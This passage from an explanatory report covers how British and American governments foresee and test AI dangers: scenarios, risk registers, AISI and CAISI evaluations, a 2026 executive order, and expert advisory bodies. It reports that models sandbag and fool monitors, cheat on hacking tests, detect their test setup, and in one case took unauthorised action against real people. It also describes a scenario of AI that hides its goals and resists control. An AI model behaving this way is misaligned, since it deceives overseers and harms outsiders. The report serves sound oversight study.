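Scenario writers describe several different futures, without giving probabilities, and ask whether a plan would work in each. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) does this for British departments, with help from the government's AI Security Institute and technology department. The office wrote an earlier set in 2023, published it in April 2025, and replaced it in June 2026 because AI, investment and world politics had changed so much.

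For the original set of scenarios, staff worked with more than 70 experts to pick five factors that were very important and very uncertain. They gave each factor two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They discarded the combinations that were implausible or contradicted themselves, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. In 2026 the office rewrote every scenario with new evidence and made job losses a separate factor from AI adoption. The six factors are now capability, access, security, adoption, job losses and international cooperation, and each scenario has a score from 1 to 5 on each.

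| World | AI's abilities by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Better than people at a minority of mental tasks | Little economic growth, limited job losses, and defences that contain most harm |
| Open Frontier | As in Slow Burn | Models that anyone can download nearly match the best ones, and malicious use is widespread |
| Augmented Growth | Equal to most people at most mental tasks | An economic boom, with humans supervising most work and allies sharing safety standards |
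| Transformation Economy | As in Augmented Growth | Mass displacement of office workers, with most of the profits going abroad |
| Take-Off | Better than experts at virtually all mental tasks | An arms race, and AI systems that hide their goals and resist control |

Suppose a department is planning a retraining scheme for junior office staff. The scheme might do well in the Slow Burn scenario, where job losses are mostly confined to junior and routine roles. In Transformation Economy, it would be far too small and might train people for jobs that AI is about to take over. The department could design a scheme that it can expand quickly and decide which employment figures would trigger an expansion. The office also suggests using the scenarios for contingency planning and early warnings. It reports wide use of the 2023 set across government, but this doesn't show that any plan improved.

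All five scenarios leave out any action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. Even in the slowest, which scores 1 for capability, AI is much better than it was in mid-2026. The office deliberately gave no odds for the scenarios, so a minister can't use them to decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off. But in its key findings, the office warns that AI could cause "serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene.

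### Britain's risk register

A risk register needs an estimate of how likely each risk is. Britain's main register is the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. The public version is the National Risk Register. The government published its latest edition on 14 July 2026, according to the landing page of the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026).

In the UK, officials in the department responsible for each risk write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. For river flooding, it is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. Using a worst case for every risk stops officials from comparing a mild flood with a severe fire. They estimate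 how likely each scenario is and score its harm in seven areas, including human welfare, the economy and essential services. Panels of experts from inside and outside government then challenge the results.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Above 25% | Catastrophic |

The likelihood score covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but two years for attacks, because attackers' plans and abilities change faster. A 5% chance therefore gets the same score in both cases, even though it works out to about 1% a year over five years and about 2.5% a year over two.

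The impact scale also does not separate large disasters from far larger ones. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* shows that the top level in the 2020 edition began at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion in economic losses. A disaster that killed 2,000 people and one that killed two million would both have received the highest score.

The 2026 edition has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Seven of the risks are new, including interference in British democracy and several kinds of digital failure (Defence Online, 2026). Many of the changes follow recent events, so even this forward-looking tool relies heavily on what has already gone wrong. Officials added "digital resilience failure" after the worldwide IT outage of July 2024, added the risk of a cyberattack on water systems after reports of such attacks, and revised the power-cut scenario after the 2025 blackout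 in Spain and Portugal.

The government classes AI, like climate change, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) assesses 26 such risks separately from the emergencies in the register, where AI has no entry of its own. Officials in charge of each emergency must still show how AI could make it worse. The UK Government guide notes that AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out.

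This works well enough for AI that makes a familiar attack cheaper, but poorly for a sudden event caused by AI itself, such as a system escaping its operators' control. The minister Dan Jarvis said in a parliamentary answer that the technology department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### What a minimum probability leaves out

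*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Security Risk Assessment excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a yearly chance below 1 in 100,000. The paper argues that these limits leave out the kind of novel, uncertain danger that advanced AI poses.

Both limits appear in a Cabinet Office description of the method, apparently from around 2019, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released. (The document converts 1 in 100,000 to 0.00001%, but the correct figure is 0.001%.) The rule was less strict for attacks, which officials could include without estimating a probability if they had credible evidence that somebody had the intent and ability to carry one out and that Britain was vulnerable.

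The two-year limit no longer applies to accidents and natural hazards. It was still in force in September 2019, when the Cabinet Office gave the written answer in Street Guide's *Emergencies* (2019). The government revised the method in 2022 to look further ahead. By the 2023 register, as ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* reports, officials were using five years for non-malicious risks and two for malicious ones, as they do today. It is less clear what happened to the probability floor, because the 2026 guide's explanation of the scales doesn't mention one and the lowest likelihood band, "below 0.2%", has no lower limit.

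A probability floor can exclude a threat that would kill more people on average than one it includes. A disaster with a 1 in 200,000 chance of killing 10 million people each year would kill an average of 50 people a year (10,000,000 ÷ 200,000), but officials leave it out because its probability is below the floor. An accident with a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people each year goes on the list, although it would kill an average of 10 people a year, one-fifth as many.

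Whether a risk meets the probability floor also depends on how officials divide up risks. If ten different disasters each have a 1 in 200,000 chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens is about 1 in 20,000. That is five times the floor of 1 in 100,000, but each disaster assessed separately would fall below it.

One reason to set a minimum probability for listed risks is that a government can't plan for everything. Another is that an estimate of 1 in 200,000 might easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred. Without a minimum, anybody could push a far-fetched story to the top of the list by imagining enough deaths. Officials also put rejected risks under review, so a risk left out of the register wasn't forgotten.

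The same document also let officials exclude a risk if there was not enough evidence to assess it, and this rule probably matters more for unprecedented threats. Nobody can show whether the yearly chance of a new kind of AI accident is above or below 1 in 100,000, so officials might exclude it for lack of evidence before they apply that threshold.

### Planning for the wrong pandemic

Mengesha and colleagues point out that an influenza pandemic was at the top of Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. When Covid-19 arrived, officials already had a worst-case scenario for an influenza pandemic and plans to go with it.

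The UK's 2017 risk register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, but its estimate of deaths was far too low. It projected up to 100 deaths from such an outbreak, according to the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021). In a Lords debate on the subject in January 2023, the committee's chair, Lord Arbuthnot, put the number of deaths from Covid-19 at about 211,000 (Parallel Parliament, 2023).

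The Cabinet Office explains that planners concentrated on influenza because they expected a plan for pandemic influenza to overlap considerably with a plan for any other disease that spreads easily through breathing. Some of the planning did carry over to Covid-19, but it had not prepared the country for people spreading the disease without symptoms. Britain also had little ready for large-scale testing and tracing, or for quarantine, because its strategy was mostly about coping with a pandemic rather than stopping one.

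The Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. It criticised officials for relying on a single worst-case scenario and recommended that they assess a wider range. When officials treat a single scenario as a forecast, they may prepare only for that scenario and neglect others.

The government has since broadened its planning. The main pandemic scenario in the 2026 register is a "disease X", in which an unknown pathogen makes as many as half the population ill, with a likelihood of 5–25% over five years. In June 2026 the UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, published its first assessment of health threats, with worst cases across seven themes, including insect-borne diseases and diseases that spread through food and water. The agency is still most concerned about respiratory infections.

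### What reviewers asked for and what changed

In January 2021, the Cabinet Office asked the Royal Academy of Engineering to review how it assessed national risks. The academy consulted more than 130 people who contributed to the assessment or used it. Some complained that the assessment compared "apples and oranges". The academy found that officials could estimate the likelihood of floods fairly well from past records, but had much less evidence for estimating the likelihood of attacks or of events that had never happened.

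The academy made 13 recommendations. It said officials should write several scenarios for each risk, review fast-changing risks more often, assess chronic risks separately, and stop using likelihood as the main guide to priorities. Its most radical proposal was to replace the chart of likelihood against impact with one of preparedness against impact, so that ministers could see which serious disasters the country was least ready for. The academy accepted that likelihood would remain useful for natural hazards, and for emergencies in which the country could not expand its response quickly.

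The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee was harsher. After hearing from 85 witnesses, it concluded in December 2021 that the assessment was "not rigorous enough to justify the confidence placed in it". It found that the assessment gave too little weight to unlikely disasters with very large effects and to how one failure can set off others. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Hilton had likewise told the committee that Britain was probably poorly prepared for risks whose likelihood is hard to estimate. The committee also objected that secrecy around the assessment kept useful information from the local officials, charities and companies that have to respond first.

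The committee wanted an independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a chief risk officer, to audit the government's plans. In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers accepted many of the committee's recommendations, rejected two and promised to consider others, including this one. They worried that a new body might make departments feel less responsible for their own risks. The UK Government (2023) later announced a Head of Resilience, a post within the existing system.

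The method has changed a good deal, but the 2026 register still plots likelihood against impact. The 2022 revision added the longer timescale and multiple scenarios, and chronic risks got their own assessment in 2025. Separating chronic risks was a sensible reform that engineers had asked for, but it is now, a little awkwardly, part of the reason the register doesn't list AI as an emergency in its own right. The government has also added a separate test of what its emergency services and departments can do, which is part of planning by capability.

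### The American approach

The United States has tried to look much further ahead. In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess events that could seriously set back civilisation or cause human extinction. The assessment must cover the next 30 years and be repeated every ten years. The act also calls for a plan to keep people alive if such an event happens.

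The department commissioned the analysis from RAND, which published it in October 2024. It covered asteroid and comet impacts, very large volcanic eruptions, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. RAND judged that pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI had been raising the overall risk and would probably keep raising it over the next decade. It treated AI largely as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe, and stressed how uncertain that judgement was.

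A 30-year view includes dangers that a two-year or five-year register would miss. But a ten-year gap between assessments suits asteroids much better than AI. The British office had to rewrite its AI scenarios after three years, while the next assessment after RAND's isn't due until the 2030s.

Permanent foresight units could fill that gap, but in 2025 the American government closed two of the best known. In March Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered the closure of the Office of Net Assessment, which had studied long-term military competition since 1973. He also asked for a plan to rebuild it around the administration's priorities. In August Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced the closure of the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a public report on the world's long-term future published roughly every four years since 1997. Her office said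 the draft of the next edition broke professional standards and promoted a political agenda at odds with the president's priorities.

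## How do governments test AI models for dangerous abilities before harm occurs?

Long-range foresight declined in the US government in 2025, but the government kept a small office that tests AI models. Britain has a much larger one. Testers measure what existing models can do, whereas scenario writers describe what may happen. A typical result is that a model given certain tools and a certain amount of computing completed a task in three out of ten attempts.

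Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tells readers of its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* not to treat the results as a forecast. A forecast would also require guessing who will use a model's dangerous abilities, against whom, and how well the victims will defend themselves.

The institute's trend line for test scores went out of date quickly. In November 2025 it estimated that AI's hacking ability, measured by the length of task a model could complete, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies task length by about 2.8 and the second by about 5.9. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, two newer models then exceeded even the faster trend, and nobody knew whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

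### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose a government worries that a chatbot could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Testers start with a threat model, an account of who might do the harm, what they would need and what stops them now. One obstacle is that laboratory work often goes wrong in ways that written instructions don't cover. A trained scientist can usually work out what happened, but a novice may not be able to. Testers therefore need to check whether an AI model could work it out for the novice.

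Testers can't safely ask people to make a weapon, so they need harmless tasks that call for the same skill. UK AISI wrote open-ended questions about common problems in biology and chemistry experiments. It later added questions that included photographs, such as one of bacterial colonies in a dish, and were worded the way a novice would ask for help.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, because a determined attacker would do the same. This step, called elicitation, can include rewriting the instructions, supplying software tools or allowing more computing power. In a set of hacking tests, two weeks of elicitation raised a leading model's score by nearly 10 percentage points.

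People with PhDs or similar experience also answered the questions, to give a baseline for the models' scores. They scored 44% on the biology problems and 38% on the chemistry problems. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that UK AISI tested could do so. The best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts, which would mean a score of roughly 83% if the comparison is with their biology score. Other AI models mark the answers, and the institute is still working on how to check their marking.

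The last step is to decide on a threshold, the score at which a result is cause for concern. UK AISI compares its results with risk thresholds that developers have set for themselves, and many developers have promised extra safeguards if a model crosses one. The experts' score is a convenient marker, but it doesn't measure danger, because beating a virologist at answering questions could matter a great deal or very little, depending on what else an attacker lacks.

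The Virology Capabilities Test, which researchers outside government published in 2025, has much the same design. Its questions cover practical problems in virology labs, and the human scores come from expert virologists.

Testers can check whether a model's good answers help real people by running an uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who don't. UK AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory procedure for recovering a virus. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure, compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

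Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds can correspond to very different success rates. If, for illustration, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. If only 2% of the internet group had succeeded, the AI group's figure would be about 9%. A government would probably react differently to these two results.

Methods for these studies are still unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American measurement agency, issued draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, only in November 2026 and is seeking comments until 22 February 2027. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

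### The British institute

The British government set up UK AISI in 2023. By late 2025 the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems, testing their skills in hacking, chemistry and biology, their ability to act without supervision, and the strength of their safeguards. No British law obliges a company to hand over a model, so the institute depends on agreements. Its announced arrangements include voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

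Tests of hacking ability have produced the clearest results. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks, and two years later they completed about half. In 2025 a model first completed an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years of human experience. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of expert-level tasks, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

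Those tasks test one skill at a time, but a real attack links many steps. UK AISI therefore built a simulated company network of about 20 computers, called "The Last Ones". Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model in the table had ten attempts.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Full takeovers in ten attempts |
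|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 17 | 1 |
| The most capable American models by July 2026 | 28.5 | 6 and 7 |

The July figures come from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test of a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 performed well behind the leading American models. On a separate set of 41 known flaws in the software that powers Google's Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running an attacker's code at will, while the leading models did so on an average of 20.

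Kimi K3's one full takeover still matters because Moonshot planned to release the model with open weights, which would let anyone download, run and alter it. A developer can block dangerous requests to a model on its own computers, but users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy. UK AISI estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open models performed like closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders who act on a worrying result from a closed model therefore have perhaps half a year to prepare before a similar ability is free to download.

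### The American centre

The American office began as the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration created in 2023. President Trump rescinded the executive order behind it in January 2025, but the office survived. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it that June as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, and its existence depends on decisions by the executive branch. It leads a taskforce on national-security testing with staff from more than ten agencies.

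CAISI also has agreements with AI companies that let its staff test their models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own, and CAISI renegotiated the two older ones to match the new administration's policy, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

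The centre's most detailed recent publications are about Chinese models. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. The results DeepSeek chose to publish suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick tests to suit its conclusion, and it included some that outsiders had not seen. On its set of difficult hacking puzzles, DeepSeek's model scored an estimated 32%, against 71% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

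To combine scores from different tests, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, then finds the values that best fit the results. The chance that a model solves a task depends only on the difference between the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI converts abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. A single scale makes it easy to compare models by date, but it hides uneven abilities. A model that was mediocre at mathematics and excellent at hacking could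 get an ordinary score.

CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025. Its hacking ability matched that of an American model from February 2026, only four months older than GLM-5.2.

CAISI has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. By then it had no permanent director and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of the White House's offices.

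### Did the White House stop CAISI from publishing?

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal cited unnamed sources who said officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On 26 June Senator Budd, a Republican, asked the administration in a letter to let CAISI's research appear "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He was responding to the press reports, so his letter doesn't confirm them.

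The centre published three model assessments after the reported instruction, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too strong. NIST's publications list includes assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from July, and one of GLM-5.3, another Z.ai model, from after its release in August. The list also includes guidance on uplift studies and on handling incidents during tests.

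All three assessments are of Chinese models. If there was an instruction, it either ended soon or mainly covered American models. The imbalance also predates June. The most recent evaluations on the list devoted to American models were conducted jointly with the British in late 2024, although CAISI has since published American models' scores for comparison. The American government therefore gives the public more information about the dangers of Chinese models than about those of the world's most capable models, which are American.

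### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, a sharp turn for an administration that had concentrated on building AI quickly. Its full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3, on frontier models, gave officials 60 days to set up four things:

- *A classified benchmark.* The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a secret process for assessing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. They share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
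- *A designation.* A model that reaches a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials.
- *Early access.* Developers can volunteer to let the government use a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners".
- *Trusted partners.* Developers and officials together choose who else gets the model early, so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

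The 30-day period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, and the public release may come later. The section does not require a developer to delay or change a model that crosses the threshold. Under the order, the section also cannot be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The benchmark therefore gives the government a way to find out about a dangerous model early, but no power to stop it. It also covers only hacking, so the ability to help somebody make a biological weapon would not qualify a model. The order does not mention CAISI, although the officials must consult its parent agency, NIST.

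The administration finished the framework for voluntary testing by early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026) reports that an official confirmed it was final but gave no details. Constantin explains in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

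The White House had still not published its framework for testing AI models in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

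The main criticism is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch a mistake. The order's text is less clear-cut. Three agencies develop the benchmark, the director has to consult several officials, and "such a determination" could refer to the threshold, the designation of a model, or both. But all of those officials work for the same president and none of their reasoning is public, so the criticism is mostly right.

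The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decision. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, since the order gives none. An extra assessor would take time, making it harder to finish the whole review within its 30-day limit.

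Critics also doubt that the agencies have enough staff. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, points out that the administration has cut CISA's workforce by a third and removed nearly all of its senior career officials.

### What the tests can miss

A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a model can score low and still have it. Claude Mythos Preview failed a second British simulation, of an attack on industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the office computers it had to pass through first. The test therefore revealed little about what it could do to the industrial equipment. Computing limits can also lower scores. The model was still improving when it reached the institute's cap, which suggests that an attacker who paid for more computing could get further. Testers can raise the cap and try harder to elicit an ability, but they can't test for a danger that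 nobody has thought of.

Success in a test can also exaggerate the danger. The simulation "The Last Ones" contains a deliberate route to the target, has no active defenders and imposes no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Claude Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had been given access. It plans to add active defenders to future simulations. Even then, a simulation can't measure how many criminals will attempt an attack. The same skill also helps defenders find and repair flaws, so its net effect depends partly on whether attackers or defenders get it first.

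A model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. When told to underperform, some models can do so subtly enough to fool automated monitors. By late 2025 UK AISI had not caught a model sandbagging unprompted, which is reassuring only if the detectors work. Classifiers that use a model's internal activity did well on small models, but they and monitors that check its written reasoning were less accurate on a larger model doing a more complicated task.

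Hiding the test from the model is difficult too. In April 2026, the institute reported putting an AI agent in a sealed environment with countermeasures to keep it from learning where it was. The agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

Models can also appear more capable than they are by cheating on tests. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Testers now read records of what the models did instead of trusting the final score, and UK AISI has released software to make that easier.

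The tests themselves carry some danger. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AI agents at the institute took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed the incident and tightened security in its test environment.

### Voluntary access and secret results

The American framework is voluntary for developers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major companies decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find problems. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (August 2026) reports that the NSA wants access to "all" models, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

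Supporters of voluntary testing can point out that the biggest American developers have already signed agreements with CAISI. Companies also get benefits such as closer security help from government experts. A compulsory scheme would cover the companies that refuse, but it would need a law, and the government would have to decide what happens to a model that fails.

Testers can examine an open-weight model without permission, but they usually have to wait until it is released. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment on 8 July. By then anyone could have downloaded the model, and no government could recall the copies. The two institutes were faster with Kimi K3. Moonshot first offered the model on 16 July and planned to release its weights by 27 July, and the institutes published their assessment on 23 July. That gave only a few days' notice, and neither institute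 had the power to stop the release.

Secrecy makes errors harder to find because outside researchers cannot tell whether the NSA's benchmark measures the right skills or whether its threshold is sensible. Taylor, who says he established CAISI, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that powerful systems need consistent checks against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret.

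Governments have good reasons to keep some of their test material secret. A detailed test of hacking or virology could teach an attacker something, and developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not. DeepSeek's model looked much stronger on the tests DeepSeek reported than on CAISI's, some of which were private.

A government can publish test results while keeping the questions secret. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks but publishes scores, methods and the main weaknesses of its tests. The NSA could do something similar, though it would risk showing foreign spies which models are most worth stealing.

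## What do expert advisory bodies add?

If an AI model takes over a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, few officials can judge on their own whether that is alarming, so governments ask outside experts. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had hired specialists to help its regulators spot signs of AI models evading human oversight. One of them was METR, a nonprofit that tests models.

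Expert bodies can also tell a government how far specialists agree, which an official can't judge after hearing from one persuasive scientist. They can warn of a danger more freely than a minister, who would soon have to explain what the government is doing about it. But the minister is free to ignore them.

Some advice comes from standing panels, which follow a subject for years. The European Group on Ethics, for example, answers requests from the Commission and can also start work on its own initiative, as it explains on the website that hosts the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. A one-off inquiry answers a single question and then dissolves, which leaves nobody to press for its recommendations, but it can propose a permanent successor. A temporary United Nations (UN) group on AI, which sat in 2023 and 2024, recommended the UN's current standing panel.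 Scientists sometimes raise the alarm themselves, usually because they are the first to see where their research is heading.

### Asilomar and the pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen showed an easy way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, so many laboratories could soon do similar work. Biologists asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, and Berg led the academy's small committee.

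In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses. Nobody had been hurt. No law enforced the pause, but as far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed it.

About 140 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated danger. The lowest level required little more than good laboratory habits, while the highest required sealed rooms with airlocks and filtered air. The scientists also proposed biological containment, the use of weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. They wanted to keep deferring a few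 experiments, such as those with genes from very dangerous microbes.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and bacteria from EK1 to EK3, and a researcher could trade one kind of protection for the other. For example, an experiment that copied random pieces of monkey DNA required either a P3 laboratory with the weakest bacteria (EK3) or a P4 laboratory with somewhat hardier ones (EK2). The rules were mandatory only for researchers who took NIH money, though companies generally followed them too.

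Evidence soon accumulated that the danger was smaller than scientists had feared. Specialists who met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a germ that causes epidemics. Government researchers then put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH loosened its rules from January 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only basic precautions.

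James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later dismissed the alarm as an overreaction. In hindsight it was probably a false alarm, but it caused fairly little disruption. Researchers paused a few kinds of experiment for some months and took extra precautions with many more for several years. The NIH could relax the rules easily because they were guidelines, not a statute, and it could revise them as results came in.

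The scientists at Asilomar also had advantages that AI researchers lack. Only a few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on public money, and no industry yet had products to sell. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. Most of the people deciding when research could resume were researchers who wanted to resume it, and not everybody trusted them. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary halt on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT.

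### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* about an organism that no one has created. They included the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter, the genome pioneer Craig Venter, and Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist who had been trying to create one and stopped. A technical report of about 300 pages set out their reasoning.

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some proteins in the opposite form, and in principle somebody could build a whole bacterium from mirror-image parts.

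Living things recognise and attack bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules. Human immune cells, for example, start much of the body's response by cutting up a microbe's proteins and displaying the pieces, but the enzymes that do the cutting would mostly fail on mirror proteins. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria would probably fail to infect mirror bacteria too. A mirror bacterium could still feed on nutrients that have no handedness, such as glycerol. The scientists concluded that it might cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread with few natural enemies.

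The 2024 paper "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" said that a mirror bacterium, one built from mirror-image molecules, was at least ten years away. It recommended that nobody make one and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. It did not call for an end to research on mirror molecules for medicines, since a molecule cannot reproduce.

Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning about mirror cells. Britain's Government Office for Science reviewed the subject, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making a mirror cell. These responses are not binding, but they came years before anyone could build one. The advice is easier to accept because few researchers lose much by agreeing to it.

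Agreeing on where research should stop is harder. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make long-lasting drugs much easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. Evidence will probably not resolve the question as clearly as it did in the 1970s. Researchers can test how immune cells react to single mirror molecules, but to test mirror bacteria in mice, they would first have to make the bacteria they want to prevent.

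### How Congress lost its technology advisers

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get technical advice without relying on the president's agencies. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. Congressional committees asked it for studies, and its staff consulted outside experts and then described the options without recommending one. It produced about 750 studies in total.

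The Office of Technology Assessment closed in September 1995, despite its balanced board and neutral tone. Its reports often took one to two years, so Congress might vote before they were finished. Some Republicans thought the office leaned towards the Democrats, and resented its doubts about President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. When Republicans won both houses in November 1994, they promised to cut government, starting with Congress itself. The office cost about $22 million a year, a tiny part of the federal budget, but few voters defended it. Many of its regular users were Democratic committee chairs who had just lost their posts.

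Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it again. Instead, in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, expanded its science and technology team.

### Three panels on AI

Governments now get advice on AI from three bodies with quite different powers.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel | EU scientific panel |
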